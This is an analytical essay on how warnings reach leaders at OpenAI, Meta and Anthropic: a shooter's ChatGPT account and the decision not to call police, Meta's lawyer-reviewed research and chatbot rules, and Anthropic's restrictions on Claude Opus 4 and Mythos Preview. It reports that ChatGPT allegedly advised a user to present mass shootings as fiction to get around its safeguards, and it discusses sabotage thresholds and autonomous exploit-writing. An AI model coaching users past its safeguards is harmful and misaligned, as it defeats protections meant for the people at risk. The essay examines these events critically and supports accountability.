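OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Both concerns are serious. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some who write about violence are novelists or are frightened by their own thoughts. People who expect a visit from the police may stop asking for help.

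False alarms are also hard to avoid, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. In an invented example, reviewers consider 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone.

| | Report every credible threat | Report only credible and imminent threats |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless users reported, out of 9,990 | 200 | 10 |

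Under the lower bar, the reviewers wrongly report only 2 percent of the harmless users, yet 200 of their 208 reports are false alarms. The police hear about roughly six more future attackers than they would under the higher bar, and about 190 more harmless people, or about 32 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if a report led to a call from a local officer who knew the family, but fewer would if it brought armed police to the door. The right bar therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI does not control.

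According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the user to present mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards. A human reviewer could also find it hard to tell messages framed this way from a story.

OpenAI also faces legal pressure over users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were. If a company reads more conversations to catch more threats, such users will have more to complain about.

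### Who decided not to call?

In OpenAI's official account to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote throughout of what "we" had found. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among the staff or say who made the decision.

The Journal, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered contacting the police.

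Later summaries changed some of these details. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) leaves out the disagreement between staff and leaders, saying that the dozen employees "ultimately decided not to" contact the authorities. The Next Web (2026) made the disagreement sharper, writing that the reviewers had seen signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". If so, the reviewers thought the case met the company's test, and the leaders disagreed with them about the risk the user posed. If the reviewers saw only possible violence, as in the Journal's version, both groups may have read the messages in the same way and disagreed about whether that was enough to call the police. A better rule would help if they disagreed about the threshold, but might make no difference if they disagreed about the user.

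The most detailed claims about who overruled whom are allegations in lawsuits. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that families of people killed or injured filed seven suits in April 2026. The suits allege that a safety team urged management to tell the police and that the company's leaders chose only to close the account. The plaintiffs also say that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

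On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the shooting filed 30 more complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their new allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect OpenAI's image. One complaint alleges that the decision was made by "Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which is how lawyers mark something that a plaintiff believes but doesn't know at first hand. The words "or by someone" also suggest that the plaintiffs didn't know who had made the decision.

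Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part. Kwon, whom Murati consulted about the Deployment Safety Board, said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals.

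The denial deserves some weight because it is specific and internal emails could prove it false. But Kwon speaks for the company that the plaintiffs are suing, and he was defending teams he runs. In the statements that Bond quoted, he didn't say who made the decision or deny that someone had overruled the reviewers. If the investigators and lawyers already reported to him in June 2025, someone in his own organisation or above it probably made the decision.

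It matters who is responsible for such a decision, because an investigator would ask how dangerous the user was, a lawyer whether the company had a duty to report, and a public relations executive how either choice would look in the news. Nobody at Cruise was responsible for telling regulators about the dragging. Someone did make the decision at OpenAI, but the public still doesn't know who it was or which question they were trying to answer.

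### Looser criteria

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February 2026 and said afterwards that the government was disappointed to hear of no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June under the new rules.

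That admission suggests the old rule strongly affected the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the new rule works, since nobody reviewing this account after the shooting would leave it unreported. A fairer test would be to give reviewers a mix of old cases, most of them harmless, without saying how any turned out, and count how many they would now report to the police.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, staff could have applied the new criteria to cases they had narrowly rejected. She did not mention any such review. A yes-or-no rule makes such a review easy to overlook because it groups cases that just missed the threshold with those that came nowhere near it.

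In *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April, OpenAI kept the word "imminent", writing that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It said that in some sensitive cases it may contact other people who are better placed to help. That gives reviewers an option between banning an account and calling the police, which better suits concerns that vary in degree.

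O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, so that a referral would reach the right officers quickly, and better detection of banned users who return. The second promise addresses a serious weakness, because the user opened another account after the ban and OpenAI did not connect the two until the police named her.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants federal rules with clear reporting thresholds for every AI company, which would take the choice of threshold away from the companies. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, also favours mandatory reporting. The law professor Eric Goldman is more doubtful. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. A legal threshold would be public and the same for every company, but someone would still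 have to decide whether each case met a standard such as "imminent" or "credible".

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first suit in British Columbia in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the planned attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than saying that some reviewers saw a credible threat. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

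British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the September lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September, the province announced its own suit in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the user's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

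By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 suits and were asking a federal judge to dismiss them all. They argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that they had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for the user. OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reported. OpenAI can consistently apologise for not calling the police and deny that the law required it to call. A ruling that it had no legal duty to call would not show that the reviewers were wrong to worry.

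OpenAI had also argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear the cases. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press, she found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to keep them secret. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police or who overruled the reviewers. The logs may let outsiders judge how alarming the June messages were, if they separate what the user wrote before the ban from what she wrote afterwards. But the staff's recommendations to their leaders are in other records, and OpenAI may try to withhold some of those under attorney-client privilege because its lawyers help decide on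 referrals.

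## Meta: research and chatbot rules reviewed by lawyers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent more than a year fighting in several courts over attorney-client privilege. Its researchers had written to each other about what the company's lawyers wanted them to do with research on teenagers.

### What the privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege keeps a confidential exchange between a client and a lawyer out of court if its purpose was to seek or give legal advice. In a company, the privilege belongs to the company, not the employee. It covers the exchange but not the facts discussed, so a researcher who tells a lawyer that a product hurts children may still have to testify about the harm. A label such as the "ACP" on Cruise's messages doesn't make a message privileged.

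Attorney-client privilege exists so that people will be honest with their lawyers. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia repeated an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". A lawyer can give that advice only after hearing the client's real plan. At an AI developer, the privilege lets an evaluator ask a lawyer whether a half-understood test result must be reported to a regulator, without worrying how the question would sound to a jury.

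The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Courts in the District of Columbia also apply it to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. The party seeking the documents must show probable cause, which is much less than proof, and a judge may read them privately before deciding.

The privilege also gives companies a reason to send awkward findings through a lawyer. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Meta then proposed two ways to make sensitive research less risky, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that the privilege would shield their communications from "adverse parties", or they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid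 terms like "illegal", much as GM had told its engineers to avoid the word "defect".

### The headset researchers

On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality headsets. They and four other current and former employees had also given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta disputes what they say about its lawyers.

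Sattizahn surveyed headset users, and 44 percent reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. Women were about twice as likely as men to say the harm had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn wrote in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that Meta told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem, and then removed the questions about emotional harm from his research. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalled raising his objections with a company lawyer, who replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

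In 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus, Meta hired Savage to study children's safety in virtual reality. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, told senators that a lawyer scrutinised all her work and that she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She turned instead to public app reviews, where users complained of adults preying on children. The reviews could not show how often this happened, so she could not tell the senators what share of children it affected.

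When a lawyer softens a report, the earlier draft may survive and somebody may remember it. But if a survey never asks about emotional harm, no draft will contain findings about it. An executive may later be told, truthfully, that "we have no evidence of emotional harm from this survey" and have no way to know that Meta removed the question.

The law can discourage a company from asking whether its users are children. American privacy law restricts what companies may do with data from children under 13. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged its underage users, it would have to remove them, which would reduce the user numbers it reports to shareholders. A lawyer who advises against counting these children may therefore be protecting the company from a legal duty while the children keep using the headsets.

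Fox News reported that Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on issues including youth safety and well-being since 2022. Neither witness had accused Meta of banning all such research, which is the charge this figure would rebut. The figure is weaker evidence that the research was adequate, because it doesn't show what the studies covered. It also counts approved studies rather than completed ones, and Savage said Meta approved her study of users' ages but never carried it out.

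Meta also said that its lawyers only gave advice, never edited results, and left research leaders to decide which studies to run. Savage called this "wholly untrue" in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) and said research leaders had repeatedly told her team to defer to the lawyers. If so, the lawyers' advice worked as an order, even though research leaders formally made the decisions. Lawyers and research leaders could then each hold the other responsible.

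### Why a lawyer should read research

The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber filed with another business group in support of Meta, defends legal review as a way to make documents more accurate. A lawyer may notice that one employee's guess reads like the company's conclusion, or that an opponent could distort a loose phrase.

Sattizahn's own figures show why that can be useful. His 44 percent included people who had experienced rudeness, which 39 percent of users reported, so a headline saying Meta's headsets had harmed nearly half their users would mislead most readers. In a survey of Facebook Marketplace, 0.16 percent of users reported physical threats or assault in the past month. Sattizahn multiplied this by about a billion users to get 1.6 million reports a month. If one respondent in a thousand had ticked that box by mistake,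 a million of those reports would be false. A reviewer who insisted on mentioning this would improve the report, although a statistician would be better qualified to do so than a lawyer.

The alleged instruction to call the headset findings industry-wide is harder to defend. Sattizahn had surveyed users of Meta's product, and the change would have attributed his results to companies he hadn't studied. It would have reduced Meta's legal risk and made the report less accurate.

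Legal review can also protect the people who take part in research. Sattizahn alleges that interviews in Germany revealed that underage children using the headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Savage replied that the researchers had interviewed a mother, who had consented and urged her older son to keep talking about his younger brother.

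Both researchers argued that the privacy laws did not apply, because nobody had interviewed the child or collected identifying details. A recording of one family member talking about another might still identify them both, so the lawyers may have had good reason to want it deleted. But Meta could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note that a child had received sexual demands. That would have protected the family's privacy and still warned the headset's designers.

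### Four documents and three courts

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had misled consumers about harm to young users. During the case, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back as privileged. They contained messages from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice about their work. When the lawyers gave that advice, Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

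| Document | The advice, according to the District of Columbia court | What a federal court in California found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable | Staff discussed changing the wording but ultimately did not |
| 3 | Block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | At most, staff discussed a redesign with lawyers, and earlier versions survived |
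| 4 | Change a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The slides changed, and earlier versions survived |

In October 2025, Judge Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to hand the documents over. She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research to limit Meta's liability. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

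She refused to reconsider in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. Meta then asked the District's Court of Appeals to overturn the order. The court declined in July, writing that it could step in only if the evidence "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That standard is demanding, so the appeal judges may have let her ruling stand despite having doubts about it.

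Two California courts reached the opposite result on the same documents in January 2026. As Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, the federal court accepted that the privilege would not cover advice to destroy evidence. But Meta had kept the earlier versions, so the court ordered it to produce those and let it keep the messages about the lawyers secret. The plaintiffs could then compare the versions to see what had changed. A state court in Los Angeles held that the privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

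The California approach is fair to plaintiffs, who need the evidence for a trial, but it does little for the executives who were supposed to see the slides in document 4. If the researchers presented the revised slides, the surviving draft could help a plaintiff three years later, but not an executive deciding in 2023 what to do about harmful content. Berman's account doesn't give the original wording, so the changes may have been trivial or may have removed the main finding.

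In August 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, took a less favourable view of Meta's position. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice and so not protected, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She still intended to examine each message separately, ruled that one exhibit was privileged, and questioned whether Sattizahn's headset research was relevant to a trial about Facebook and Instagram.

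A researcher who asks a lawyer about a draft today can't know which of these approaches a court will take. The business groups argued that such uncertainty discourages candour, which is plausible, since people may write less in a message if they are unsure it will stay private. But a company that could count on secrecy would have more reason to send every troubling result through its lawyers.

### What reached the executives

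Evidence from the 2026 trials suggests that Meta's leaders knew about at least some of the research. In March, jurors in New Mexico watched a recorded deposition of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that covered what Meta's leaders had learned from internal studies of young users' bad experiences (Lee, 2026). A lawyer for the state suggested that users had told Zuckerberg personally for years that the products were addictive. Zuckerberg objected to the word "addictive", which he said people sometimes use colloquially, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*.

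In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram was harming some teenage girls, Zuckerberg suggested to two senior colleagues that the company do less research of this kind, according to an email unsealed in the New Mexico case. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes him observing that Apple did not seem to study such harms. He had identified a real problem, since a company that looks for harm creates evidence against itself that can leak, and a rival can avoid that risk by not looking.

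The email also suggests that if the lawyers discouraged studies in 2022 and 2023, they may have been doing roughly what the chief executive wanted, rather than keeping researchers' concerns from him. If he preferred fewer studies, a rule that sent him every study unedited would not have helped much.

In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Instagram had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026). His testimony resembles Savage's account of the headsets. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety. On 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta agreed to add safety features for children and pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, which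 left the jury with nothing to decide, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In September, lawyers for people with injury claims against Meta asked the court to appoint a special master, an independent expert, to check which documents were really privileged, Law360 reported.

### Chatbot rules that every department approved

On 14 August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's AI chatbots were allowed to say. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed some false medical information and some statements that demeaned people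 because of their race.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company withdrew the passages on romantic conversations with children and said they were errors and contradicted its policies. It had not revised some other passages that Reuters questioned.

The approvals don't show whether anyone had weighed the harm to a child. A lawyer might have checked whether an answer was illegal, a policy specialist whether the company could defend it to a government, and an engineer whether the people training the chatbot could apply the rule consistently. All three could have approved the passage without asking how a lonely 12-year-old would respond to a flirtatious chatbot. The ethicist seems most likely to have asked, but an approval at the front of a long document can't show which pages someone read or what they thought of them. Some reviewers may have noticed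 the passage and accepted it.

Several approvals can provide little protection, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose four reviewers work independently and each has a 70 percent chance of spotting a dangerous rule. The chance that all four miss it is 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1 percent. If each reviewer instead skims the document because three others are also checking it, and the chance of spotting the rule falls to 10 percent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent. One careful reviewer would miss it only 30 percent of the time.

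Meta also had research relevant to these rules. A document from the whistleblowers showed that the company had surveyed parents about children's use of generative AI as early as December 2023. The parents were worried about inappropriate content and wanted more controls. Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg about the document that September, but they did not say whether anyone who approved the chatbot rules had seen the survey.

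## Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview: test results that led to restrictions

Several departments at Meta approved its chatbot rules, but their approvals don't show which question each department answered. A safety framework is supposed to settle who answers which question before anyone knows how a particular model will score. The developer names the dangers it is worried about, sets a capability threshold for each and appoints the people who will judge the results.

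Anthropic has twice restricted a model after its own tests raised concerns. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model had, and in April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. Both times, the testers' concerns reached people who acted on them before any known harm. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders have no internal emails to check it against.

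### How the framework carries evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could:

- help people with basic scientific training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- sabotage work that people trust it with, such as training its successors, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
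- automate or dramatically speed up research, which Anthropic for now assesses only for AI research.

The research threshold is defined as automation doubling the speed of AI progress. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency combined, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

Every three to six months, staff set out the evidence on each danger in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to respond before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report.

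In May 2025 the same two officers made a narrower decision, based on a different document. Staff wrote a Capability Report on a new model, and the officers chose which "AI Safety Level" the model needed. Each level was a standard set of safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining these levels for future models because it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. It now asks for an argument about the overall risk.

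Outsiders have gained a larger role in reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) finished a trial report on whether Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and published it with criticism from an internal team and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk.

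### Opus 4: a score just under the line

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned helping people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons. In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group used only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

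According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. This ratio was below 2.8, the highest that Anthropic had judged would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

The margin was thin, however. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the spread among about nine people in each group, the statistically plausible range for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6, which extends well past 2.8.

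The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was also flawed because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic also had a criterion based on raw scores, perhaps for this reason.

Other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
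| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |

This table could support either decision. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, and everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic also said it was unsure how much a better plan on paper would help someone in a real laboratory, where hands-on skill matters. Some of the experts it surveyed thought people overstate the need for that skill.

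Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and summarised the results, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the summary. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents. Anthropic had tested several versions of the model during training, and it gave them the scores for every version so that they would see a strong result from an earlier version even if the final one did worse. In its account of the decision, Anthropic did not describe the stress-testing team's objections or say whether anyone had argued for the lower standard.

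Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. This was hardly more precise than the report from OpenAI's testers a month earlier that GPT-4o seemed "slightly off". But Anthropic cited its testers' impression as a reason for caution, whereas OpenAI had given good measurements more weight than its testers' doubts.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

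The officers applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. They could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, though they never concluded that it had. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could keep a model on the lower standard only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so unclear evidence counted in favour of the stricter safeguards.

The rule changes who has the burden of proof. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers looked for proof that the booster would fail, and the engineers had none. If NASA had asked for proof that the joint would seal in the cold, the same limited data would have been reason to stop the launch. In the invented hacking case, the measured score was below the threshold, but the reruns suggested that the true score was probably above it. A committee could release that model if it required proof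 of danger, but not if it required proof that the score was safely below the threshold.

A rule like this also protects a tentative warning as it moves up a company. An evaluator who writes "probably under, but we can't be sure" has given the executive a reason to act, so nobody needs to exaggerate to get attention. A manager who removes the doubt from the summary changes the decision, so the omission is easier to notice and harder to excuse.

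How much precaution makes sense depends on how much of a burden it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and that safeguards with drawbacks equal to 10 units would prevent all of it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. If the only protection is a long delay with drawbacks equal to 400 units, the chance has to exceed 40 percent. A developer that "cannot rule out" danger has a good enough reason to adopt a safeguard that imposes little burden, but people will resist the same reason for one that imposes a lot.

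Opus 4's safeguards placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to prepare the stricter standard for its next top model whether or not tests required it. Other AI models, called classifiers, would monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They would wrongly block some harmless questions and add moderately to the cost of running the model. Anthropic also strengthened its protections against model theft. It could still launch Opus 4, and it reserved the right to return to the lower standard if further tests showed that the model was safe enough.

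The officers could therefore heed the warning and still launch the model. Other developers could copy this good planning, but the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been a year from ready.

### Mythos Preview: a finding without a threshold

Anthropic was worried about Mythos Preview before it had finished training the model. According to its *System Card* (2026), early signs of strong abilities led the company to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testers then found that the model could, without human help, discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them.

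*Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that in a test of attacks on the Firefox 147 browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview also solved every exercise in Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in its own tests that the model could attack vulnerable networks in several stages, work that would take human professionals days.

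On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use only. These partners could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had an equally good model.

None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, and Anthropic said in a system card footnote that the policy had not required the restriction. Before Challenger's launch, an inspection crew did not report an alarmingly cold reading from the booster because no launch rule covered it. At Anthropic, the hacking finding changed the release even though no threshold covered it. Somebody must have recognised the finding's importance and told people with the authority to act.

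Anthropic wrote that "we decided" on limited access to Mythos Preview, but the published record doesn't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive or a larger group made that decision about the model's hacking ability, or what they read beforehand. The officer made the final judgement on how the model affected the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but that assessment covered the four thresholds and concluded that the risks remained low. There is good evidence that a warning reached the people who made the decision, but it offers little guidance to another company that wants to copy the process.

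### What Epoch AI found

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which Anthropic had claimed for the model.

The evidence on exploiting flaws supported Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

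Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored similarly. Epoch AI found that the sceptics were often using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version the partners received. GM's investigators had a similar problem when two different ignition switches shared a part number.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the partners may have found more flaws only because they searched harder. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

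Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access would probably force companies to repair flaws much faster. This supports the restriction, since attackers gain most from a model that can turn a known flaw into a working attack. However, Epoch AI's review relied partly on tests run by Anthropic and its partners, and it did not examine how Anthropic made its decision.

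### Do restrictions suit the company?

The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected a commercial motive for the limited release. According to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier pushes back on Claude Mythos cyber hype* (2026), he argued that withholding a "scary" model had won Anthropic a lot of publicity, and that older public models could find similar flaws. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* notes that some people saw it as posturing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

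Anthropic probably benefited from the restriction. Describing a product as too powerful to sell also advertises it, and the partners were large organisations that might become customers. However, Anthropic also gave up, for a time, the money it would have made by selling the model to everybody. A restriction can also be both profitable and justified. On Epoch AI's evidence, Schneier's argument that the model's abilities were not unique is fairly strong for finding flaws but weak for exploiting them.

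Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that job applicants and customers reward companies for behaving responsibly. If he is right about the rewards, commercial motives will sometimes favour caution. They would do so most reliably when outsiders can see the caution, as they can when a company withholds a model, and least reliably when outsiders would never learn about the risk.

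### Rules that the company can rewrite

A threshold restrains a developer only if the developer can't move it when a model approaches it. Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since 2023. Its board approves each change after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the differences, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

Some changes have loosened the policy at convenient moments. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, the month Opus 4 launched, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model, from the list of attackers that the stricter standard had to stop. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that few employees could carry out such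 a theft. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published as Opus 4 launched, criticized the company's record more harshly.

The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic argued that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. That may be true, but under the new policy a test result no longer leads automatically to a pause.

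The new policy changes the burden of proof for the research threshold, because a model now counts as having crossed it only if Anthropic determines that it has. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Similar doubt about biological weapons had been enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter standard to Opus 4.

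In July, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. The company argued that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. But under this definition, AI could take over much of the research without crossing the threshold.

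METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but disagreed about the threshold, thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Anthropic had shown METR a private version of its August report and could redact confidential details from the review, but METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The published disagreement is good evidence that the review was more than a formality.

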